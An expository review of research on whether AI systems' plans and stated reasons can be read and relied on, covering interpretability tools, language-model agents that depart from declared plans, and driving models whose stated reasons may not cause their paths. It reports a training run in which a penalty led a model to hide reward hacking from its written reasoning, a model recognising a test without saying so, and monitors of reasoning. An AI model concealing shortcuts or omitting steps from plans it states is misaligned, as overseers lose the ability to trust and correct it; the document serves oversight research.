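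An auditor can then read what the model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Hidden considerations of this kind make simulated tests of language models hard to trust. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave did better when they had this tool.

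However, the training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, and a description could help with that while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main audit findings with other methods. An overseer who had to check every description this way would lose much of the convenience.

As of December 2026, tools that turn activations into text are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but the company doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A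 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, language-model agents will do more of their planning implicitly, and overseers who rely on written plans will see less of it.

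Some researchers are more optimistic about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he's right, auditors could skip some of the tools meant to untangle a network before they read it. But they would still need to understand how the neurons work together. Even after labeling most of the DRC's channels, Taufeeque and colleagues had to study the connections between them to learn how the agent chooses a route.

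### The work involved

An overseer can log MuZero's or Thinker's rollouts from the first move and read the planned actions directly. The overseer may need a decoder to see the predicted positions, but doesn't need to prove that the search affects the agent's choice, because the agent's code shows how it does.

To read the DRC's plan, Bush and colleagues needed a good hypothesis, records of thousands of games, and 50 hand-designed levels for the main causal tests. Researchers have to repeat some of this work when the agent changes. To track how the plan developed early in training, Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each of 50 saved versions of the agent, using 1,500 new games each time, or 75,000 in total. Computers did most of this work, and nobody had to label the data by hand because the labels came from the agent's later moves.

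Labeled examples of rare and dangerous events would be much harder to collect. If a car runs a red light once in 10,000 trips, collecting 100 examples to train a probe would take about a million trips. Developers could produce the examples in a simulator instead, but then the probe would depend on the simulator being realistic, a problem that reading activations was supposed to avoid. A probe for the car's intended path would be easier to train, since every trip provides examples, and a separate program could compare that path with the traffic light.

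The work does get easier with practice. After inspecting one DRC by hand, Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple automatic method to label the channels of four more separately trained DRCs, and found the same mechanisms. A company that keeps the same design between updates might be able to do the same. General-purpose tools could reduce the work further. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from an improved tool for reading the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. It recovered the steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

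Reliability may therefore be a bigger obstacle than labour. If a probe or a written description misses part of a plan, the overseer may have no way to tell, because there is no other record to compare it with. As a condition of accepting hidden planners, regulators could reasonably require developers to supply a tested tool for reading the plans with each update, along with the tool's error rate on situations it wasn't trained on. An outside inspector couldn't build the tool or measure its error rate without access to the network's activations.

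## Whether language-model agents carry out the plans they state

Many language-model agents write a plan before they start work, so an overseer who can't see the model's activations can often still read its plan. Suppose an agent plans to clean up a company's database by backing it up, checking the backup, and then deleting all records older than ten years. An overseer would probably approve this plan, mainly because the backup comes first. But the approval is only useful if the agent makes the backup before it deletes anything.

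MuZero's code turns the results of its search into a move, so its overseers don't have to worry that it will ignore those results. Most language-model agents have no such link between plan and action. They typically run in a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model reads the history of the task, writes a short thought, takes one action, sees the result and starts again. The plan is an early part of that history, and the model can follow it, reinterpret it or ignore it. Designers can instead have an ordinary program hold the plan and give the model one step at a time. For example, the program would send the step "back up the database" and send the next one only after the model has worked on it.

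### Plans as text and plans run by a program

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared these designs using three models and four sets of tasks. ALFWorld is a text-only simulated household, with tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from software projects.

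The researchers ran each model in the ReAct loop without a plan, and again in the same loop after it had written a plan. They also had a program run the plan in one of four ways:

- With a fixed plan, the model writes every step in advance, and the remaining steps stay the same even if one fails.
- With a sequential plan, the model can rewrite the remaining steps after seeing the result of each one.
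- With a hierarchical plan, the model splits the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks, which the program hands to separate workers.
- With search, the model writes several competing plans, the program runs each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best result.

The researchers wrote a rule-based checker to test whether the agents followed a plan that they had only as text. It matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step that the checker could score appeared in the planned order, with any number of extra actions in between. In one example, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The run could still pass even though the agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug.

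Most runs failed this test on three of the four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the planned order.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Gemma was much less likely to carry out long plans in order than short ones. On ALFWorld, it kept the planned order in 49.6% of runs with four or five planned steps, but in only 4.8% with six or seven. If every step were equally likely to break the order, the rate for the longer plans would have been about 36%. Plan type probably explains part of the gap. Gemma's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and its hierarchical plans averaged 10, and it kept the order in fewer than 1% of the hierarchical ones. A list of steps may be easier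 to follow from memory than a tree of subgoals.

An agent can have good reason to depart from the order of steps in its plan. If it plans to look for a tomato in the fridge and then sees one on the counter, it makes sense to skip the fridge. An overseer who used the plan as a forecast would be wrong, but an auditor might not mind. The database agent's backup is different because the plan's safety depends on the order of the steps.

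The exact percentages are also uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.35. The checker's kappa with each person was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34. The checker's errors can't easily explain a fall from nearly half to almost none. But if two careful readers often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, it will be hard to check agents against plans written in ordinary language.

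### What dispatching the steps guarantees

When a program hands out the steps of a plan, it fixes their order, so Oota and colleagues didn't need the checker. The program logs which step it handed over and when. An overseer who has read a fixed plan therefore knows what the agent will attempt next, however long the plan is.

It's much less certain that the agent will finish the steps. The researchers limited every run to 24 actions in the environment. On ALFWorld, the agents finished all the steps of a fixed plan in 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, where they tested two of the models, the figure was 1%. There, DeepSeek's fixed plans averaged 4.8 steps, and it completed 1.4 of them.

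Yet DeepSeek fixed about 37% of the bugs using fixed plans, so it must have solved many of them without completing its plan. It may have done the work of later steps during earlier ones. The program controls which step the model receives, but the model chooses its actions within that step. If the database agent started deleting records during the backup step, the log would still show the steps in the approved order.

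Dispatching the steps also helped the agents succeed, although the size of the gain depended heavily on the kind of plan. These are DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld when the researchers used the same method for every task:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan as text | 48% |
| Fixed plan, run by a program | 56% |
| Sequential plan, run by a program | 63% |
| Hierarchical plan, run by a program | 84% |
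| Search, run by a program | 92% |

A plan in text form made little difference to performance. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek did slightly worse with the text plan than with no plan. The fixed plan, which is the easiest to forecast from, scored only eight percentage points higher than the text plan on ALFWorld and about one point higher on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the benefit on ALFWorld came from breaking the task into parts or trying several plans, so enforcing the plan does not explain all of it.

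Search made more attempts than the other methods, running a little over three candidate plans per ALFWorld task on average. To test how much this helped, the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge pick the best run. This solved 53% of the tasks, and would have solved only 60% if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one. Extra attempts therefore don't explain most of search's advantage on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the repeated runs without a plan did slightly better than search.

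Of the four modes, search comes closest to explicit planning. It uses the benchmark as a perfect simulator, which works because ALFWorld can start over after each attempt. The database agent would need a copy of the database to experiment on. The overseer could then check a full record of the successful run and its results, which would be better evidence than a plan, before anyone repeated those actions on the real data.

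The models weren't good at choosing between the modes. DeepSeek solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the mode itself and 92% when the program always used search. Across all the benchmarks, the models' choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. A designer who wants a readable kind of plan therefore has little reason to let the model choose, although the best mode varied between models and benchmarks.

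### Plans that look good

Oota and colleagues found little correlation between how sensible an agent's plan was and whether the agent succeeded at ALFWorld tasks. They had another language model score each plan from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The correlation between this score and success was at most 0.18 in either direction for each combination of model and method they checked, which would account for about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's plans in the text-only condition scored 2.84, tied with its sequential plans for its highest score, but it solved fewer tasks with them than with any kind of plan that a program ran.

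Many of the scores were close to the maximum, which alone would make a strong correlation unlikely. The judge was also a fairly small model, Gemma-4-26B, and an expert might do better. The result is only about whether plans succeed, so a reviewer might still be able to spot a harmful step. Still, an overseer who finds nothing wrong with a plan shouldn't become much more confident that it will work.

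### Plans that the designer supplies

Designers of many programming agents put a plan in the agents' instructions, so the agents don't have to invent one. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of four models in SWE-agent, a popular framework for fixing bugs. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The instructions recommend this plan, but the framework doesn't enforce it.

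The researchers labelled each action with its phase and combined three measures into a compliance score:

$$PC = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent enters a phase the plan didn't include.

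The score is rather lenient. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped both the reproduction and the validation, yet it scores 0.63, because its coverage and order are each 0.5 and its fidelity is 1. An agent that does everything but reproduces the bug before looking at the code scores 0.91. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't rule out a missing safety check.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, Devstral-small scored about 0.92 for plan compliance, DeepSeek-V3 about 0.84 and GPT-5 mini about 0.76. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 when it fixed the bug and 0.42 when it didn't. The reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three, but all four fixed more bugs. The researchers think that a plan loses influence as the history fills up with files and error messages, and that reminders keep the agent from drifting into irrelevant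 work.

High compliance doesn't prove that an agent is following the plan, because it may have learned the same routine in training. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four phases in the standard order. GPT-5 mini also kept much of the routine, though it often skipped reproducing the bug. Bush and colleagues faced the same problem with the DRC, so they changed its plan to see whether its behaviour changed too. Liu and colleagues did something similar by telling the agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug.

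Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first when the plan put the phases in a new order. In the runs where it fixed the bug, its score for order was 0.75, compared with 0.99 under the usual order. An agent that ignored the new order completely would also score 0.75, since three of the four phases would still be in sequence. Devstral-small, the most compliant model in the study, therefore seems to have kept to its habits when the plan conflicted with them. An overseer could have forecast its behaviour quite well from past runs, but would have been wrong to rely on the new plan.

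Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and the drop was large for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least. Leaving out a single phase could do more damage than having no plan. For example, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. The incomplete plan apparently discouraged the models from reproducing bugs and gave them no useful step to take instead.

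The comparison between a poor plan and no plan is less clear for DeepSeek-R1. When its plan left out the reproduction phase, it wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended many runs early. It had even more of these failures when the researchers merely added a summary at the end of the plan. Its poor results therefore partly reflect trouble with the framework, and may be weak evidence about the quality of the plans.

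Compliance also fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. The researchers had only 31 usable bugs from this set, but if the result holds more widely, agents will follow their plans less reliably in difficult and unfamiliar work, where an overseer has the fewest past runs to consult.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

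Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the model to see how much a plan affects its later computations. Early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks, they asked Llama-3.1-70B for a step-by-step plan and then let it continue. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the request and the plan missing from the history. Just before each action, they compared the activations in the two versions:

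$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{with plan}},\, h_{\text{without plan}})$$

Each *h* is the list of activations in one layer, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The contrast is 0 if the directions are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Over 15 layers, the contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

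The drop suggests that the plan lost most of its influence within one action, but it could have other causes. Both versions of the history contain the thoughts the agent wrote while it had the plan. If its first thought was "I'll take the mug to the sink, as planned", the version without the plan still contains part of the plan. The contrast would then shrink even if the plan mattered as much as before. Removing the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it, which may account for some of the initial difference. Mehta and Datta point out that replacing the plan with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these effects.

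The pattern also differed between models. In Qwen3-32B, which writes long reasoning before it acts, the contrast grew over the task to about 0.13. This was an exploratory test on 15 tasks with longer runs, so it can't show why the models differ, but it is a reason not to assume that plans fade quickly in every agent.

A drop in the contrast might warn an overseer that an agent is about to leave its plan. In 74% of 31 runs that a judge model had marked as departing from the plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the departure, on average about four and a half steps earlier. But the contrast fell early in Llama's runs generally, so the drop would have come before many later events anyway. It would be a useful warning only if it were also rarer in runs that stay on plan.

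Mehta and Datta separately tested what happens when an agent's software deletes old messages to save space. Llama succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding occasional reminders gave 24.7%. The surviving records aren't enough to calculate error bars, so the small differences may be chance. The large drop from the full-history result suggests that a plan isn't much use to an agent without a record of what it has already done. An agent that plans to fetch a mug and clean it, for example, also needs a record of whether it has the mug.

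Repeating the plan didn't help in another of their tests either. On 30 ALFWorld tasks, the numbers solved with and without reminders differed by at most one. Liu and colleagues did find an improvement, possibly because fixing a bug usually means reading long files and error messages, which gives an agent more opportunity to lose track of its plan. Thirty tasks are also too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

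### Reasoning written just before an action

A language-model agent usually writes some reasoning before each action. This reasoning should predict the action better than a plan written at the start of the task, because the agent has seen the latest results and has little time left to change its plan. But the prediction depends on the reasoning including what the agent is about to do, and training can interfere with that.

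Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to stop reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and didn't contribute to any model the company released.

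By the end of the run, terms related to hacking had become 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions had risen by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

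Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the earlier drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution probably applies to stated plans. If a company trained its agents by penalising plans with forbidden steps, the agents might leave those steps out of their plans but still take them.

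Some models may be better than others at leaving things out of their written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes there than any other current model. This wasn't apparent when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

A different problem is that long reasoning may lead to less predictable mistakes even when the model is hiding nothing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split their errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share that comes from variance *incoherence*:

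$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias, a variance of 4 and an incoherence of 1. Both have an average squared error of 4, but an overseer can predict only the first model's next answer.

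Across the tasks and models studied, incoherence was higher when the models spent longer reasoning and acting. An overseer therefore shouldn't take a long, careful-looking chain of reasoning as a sign that the agent would do the same thing again. This matters most to someone who approves an agent after reading its plan from a trial run, since the next run may fail in a different way. The study didn't test whether reasoning predicts the action that follows it in the same run, so reading the current run's reasoning may still be useful.

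### What makes a plan binding

A standard vocabulary for plans would make them easier to audit. When two of the researchers on the SWE-agent study labelled 320 actions by phase, their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic ones (kappa of 0.99). Assigning an action to one of four standard phases is evidently much easier than deciding whether a run followed a free-form plan. But a standard vocabulary wouldn't ensure that the agent follows its plan. Devstral-small had a clear plan made of those same phases and still kept to its old order.

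The program that runs an agent is what binds it. To protect the database, that program has to do more than dispatch the steps in order. Under the rules for a fixed plan in the study by Oota and colleagues, a failed step doesn't change the steps that follow, so the program would dispatch the deletion even if the backup had failed. Before dispatching the deletion, the program should test whether a usable backup exists instead of relying on the model's report. It could also withhold permission to delete records until that test has passed, which would stop the model from deleting anything during an earlier step.

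Changes to the plan need similar treatment. An agent with a sequential plan can rewrite the remaining steps whenever it sees a new result, so the plan an overseer approved may soon be out of date. The program could pause for approval after every revision, although people may not read the tenth version as carefully as the first. It could instead pause only when a revision affects a step that matters for safety.

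Liu and colleagues argue against making agents comply as strictly as possible, because agents sometimes improve on their plans and following a bad plan can do harm. Designers can instead enforce only a plan's safeguards. The database agent could choose which tables to clean first and how to find the old records, as long as the program blocks every deletion until the backup has passed its check.

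## Whether a driving model's stated reason predicts its path

A driving vision-language-action model outputs two plans. One is a path, which lists the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. The other is a short sentence that states a manoeuvre and the reason for it, such as "Slow down for the red light ahead". A passenger would rather read the sentence than the coordinates, and an investigator might hope to learn from it why the car braked.

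Much of the evidence concerns Alpamayo, a family of openly available models from the chip company NVIDIA. Each path it produces has 64 points and covers 6.4 seconds. The car's controller steers along this path, so the path is a direct forecast of the car's movement, but only until the next plan replaces it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum point out in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) that this may happen every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h would drive 1.4 metres of an 89-metre path, less than 2%, before getting a new one. The rest of the path is a good forecast only if successive plans are similar.

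The controller never reads the stated reason, so the reason is useful as a forecast only if the path follows it. Language-model agents often depart from the plans they write, and a driving model can do so even more easily because a separate network produces its path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this design in Alpamayo. A language model takes in the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, and writes the reason. A path decoder then refines random noise, step by step, into acceleration and curvature values, which determine the path. The decoder can draw on everything the language model has stored, including the images and recent motion, so it could compute a good path without using the reason.

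NVIDIA tried to link the model's stated reasons to its path through the training data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on an early version of the model, describes a dataset in which each reason is tied to an explicit driving decision and includes only the causes that motivated that decision. This should teach the language model to write relevant reasons, but it doesn't force the decoder to use them.

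A passenger who only wants a forecast can use a stated reason that doesn't cause the path, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. But an engineer who hopes to correct the path by correcting the reason needs a causal link, as does an investigator who wants an explanation. As with probes, a reason that matches the path without causing it may stop matching in unfamiliar conditions.

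### Editing the reason

Researchers usually compare paths by their *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between corresponding points:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the positions on the two paths at time step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. If two paths are 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart at their four points, the ADE is 2 metres. Normally a human driver took one of the paths, so the ADE measures the error in the model's prediction. It can also compare two paths from the same model, in which case it measures how much the path changed, but not whether it improved.

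Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used it in this second way to test four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, replaced the model's reason with an edited version, and had the model produce a new path. Some edits changed the stated decision, such as from nudging left to nudging right. Others removed the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect.

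To put the results on a common scale, they blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
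| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Removing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had slightly less effect than paraphrasing it, so that figure is negative. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. They moved its path by about half a metre on average, or 14% to 19% of the camera effect.

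Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason, however, moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model seems to drive much the same without a reason, though a wrong one can misdirect it. An overseer therefore can't assume that the reason normally produces the path, even though changing the reason affects the path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. That's fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but the percentages probably understate how responsive Alpamayo-1.5 is. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while switching from a left nudge to a right one may require the path to move by only a metre or two, so a model that obeyed every edit could still score far below 100%.

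### False reasons on an empty road

The ADE shows that a path moved, but not whether it moved in the direction the edited reason called for. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested the direction in CARLA, a driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced the model's reasons with ones about braking for a pedestrian or car that wasn't there, or about accelerating.

Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned path as the false reasons implied. The distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres when the reason cited an imaginary pedestrian and by 0.39 metres when it cited an imaginary car, and rose by 0.08 metres when the reason called for acceleration. When the researchers repeated the false reason about the car at every step, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. These results are strong evidence that the meaning of the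 reason influences the path.

ORION's reasons also affected its path, but their meaning mattered little. A reason that ORION had written before braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average when inserted at other moments. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated changes of speed matched its actual ones more often than Alpamayo's did, probably because ORION's text and path both respond to the same images. If so, someone who only compared stated and actual changes of speed would have wrongly picked ORION over Alpamayo as the model that acts on its reasons.

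A causal link between the reason and the path can also make the car more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and gave Alpamayo-1.5 a false reason to accelerate, that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had stopped every time when it wrote its own reasons. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Apparently the images can override the text if the obstacle is obvious enough. An error in the reason, such as a missed pedestrian, may otherwise carry over into the path.

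Alpamayo's developers trained it on real footage, which looks different from CARLA's images. This difference probably makes the model rely on text more than it would on a real street, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds. That caveat doesn't apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

### Models that drive as well without reasons

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a causal link between a driving model's stated reason and its path. The team trained its own models on about 50,000 examples from real drives. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.6 on a three-second planning test, as did a model trained to output only the path. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.9. Replacing the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one barely changed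 its score. But the score fell to 54.6 for a model trained without the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal.

They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a car moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for going left but then planned a path to the right. They propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the path comes mostly from the car's recent motion.

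The result is convincing for these models, but a model can pass the test without seeing the road, which leaves very little for reasoning to contribute. Over three seconds, a car's speed and recent motion largely determine where it will be. Song and colleagues showed that training a model to write reasons doesn't by itself make it use them, especially when it has an easier way to find the path. Their models also differ in design from Alpamayo-1.5, which responded to edited reasons in both studies that tested it.

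Alpamayo-1.5 may show this because it had an extra round of reinforcement learning, which included a reward for agreement between reason and action. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, which didn't have this extra round. They point out that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the extra round may not explain the whole difference.

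### Fog, noise and changed explanations

An overseer might still be able to use a changed reason as a sign that the path has changed, even if the reason didn't cause the change. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then repeated each scene with simulated fog, camera noise or changed brightness. The new path differed from the original by an average of 4.1 metres when the stated reason stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed.

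Those distances are large partly because they combine the differences at all 64 points instead of averaging them. Spread evenly over the path, 21.8 metres comes to about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A shift of 2.7 metres is still enough to take a car out of its lane, whereas half a metre generally isn't.

Treating a changed reason as an alarm caught 65% of the large changes in the path, and 83% of the alarms were correct. A car on the road couldn't use this alarm directly because it has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with, but it might compare its reasons from one moment to the next. The reasons themselves didn't indicate which images were bad, since the model was about as confident that the lane was clear in bad images as in good ones.

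Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the connection as correlational, since fog could disturb the reason and the path separately. They also found that the path error was 11.8% lower when Alpamayo-R1 wrote a reason than when they stopped it after a single token. This gives some support to a causal link, but the extra computation could also help regardless of what the words mean. The researchers acknowledge that their test changed how much text the model could generate as well as the reasoning.

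Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, looked for the opposite case, in which the path changes but the reason doesn't. They blurred and partly covered the front camera's images in 265 trials with the same model. In 38 trials (14.3%), the path changed but the reason stayed identical, so someone reading only the reasons would have missed the change. Both changed in 83.4% of trials, which the researchers classify as faithful.

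That label is too generous, because Alpamayo-R1 gave different reasons for the same unaltered images in 88 of the study's 100 scenes when only the random seed changed. A new reason is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the blur, and even weaker evidence that the reason produced the new path. The study is mostly evidence against relying on these reasons, but it can't show whether they affect the path.

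### Whether the car goes the way it said

A more direct test for forecasting is to compare the model's unedited reason with its own path. Manalu and colleagues did this for every scene in which the reason committed the car to going left or right, checking which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's stated and actual directions agreed in 187 of 202 cases (93%), even though its path had responded so little to changes in the reason's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5's agreed in only 71 of 155 cases (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), so their stated reasons predicted direction about as well as chance.

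Yu and colleagues got a much better result for Alpamayo-1.5. They collected 150 of its outputs in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, choosing varied scenes. People first judged each reason without seeing the path. They counted it as reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Only 100 of the 150 reasons passed, and most of the others cited something that the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane changes.

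The path matched the reason in 74 of the 100 reliable cases. The annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). These numbers are small, and one person did most of the labelling, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

The mismatches included cases where the stated reason described a complete stop but the car only slowed down, or described a lane change but the car stayed in its lane. Even when the stated reason described a sensible action, a passenger who relied on it to predict the car's path would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

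### A left nudge that ends on the right

The two results for Alpamayo-1.5, 46% and 74%, seem to conflict. Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured direction differently.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car did move 1.5 metres left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path can seem to contradict the reason because the road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line drawn along the car's initial heading.

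The bend doesn't have to be sharp for this to happen. A car that drives a distance *s* along a bend of radius *R* ends up sideways from its initial heading by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 50 km/h, the path's length *s* is 89 metres. Setting *y* to 1.5 metres gives a radius of about 2.6 kilometres, which most drivers would hardly notice as a bend. On any tighter right-hand bend, a car that nudges left by 1.5 metres will still end up to the right of its initial heading.

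A test based on the path's endpoint may therefore understate how often the car does what it said. If roads bend left and right equally often, and the bends are larger than the nudges, the test would find agreement only about half the time, even for a model that always nudged as stated. Manalu and colleagues found close to that rate for both Alpamayo models. They also found that Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median, as we would expect if road shape mostly determined the endpoints.

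This is an inference, because nobody has rescored their paths against the lanes. It would also have to account for AutoVLA's strong result on the same test. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, so many were probably turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good indicator of direction. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both what it writes and where it goes.

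Mayumu and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. They found that Alpamayo-R1's path matched its stated reason in every case where that reason described nudging or keeping its lane. However, Manalu and colleagues found agreement near chance for the same model. Perfect agreement is also suspicious, and may mean the check on nudges was lenient.

Their average consistency across all outputs was only 48.3%, mainly because of speed. When the model's text described a stop, the path matched it 62.1% of the time. This test may also be too strict, because it required the car to be nearly stationary by the end of the 6.4-second path. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs more than nine seconds to stop, so an accurate "stop for the red light" could fail the test.

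To settle the disagreement over direction, researchers could score each of the 155 Alpamayo-1.5 paths from Manalu's test twice, by its endpoint and by its movement within the lane. People who hadn't seen either score could then judge whether each path matched the model's stated reason. A quicker check would use only straight roads, where the two measures should agree. If the stated direction still matched the path only about half the time there, the disconnect would be real. If it matched in most cases, the road's shape probably caused the low figure.

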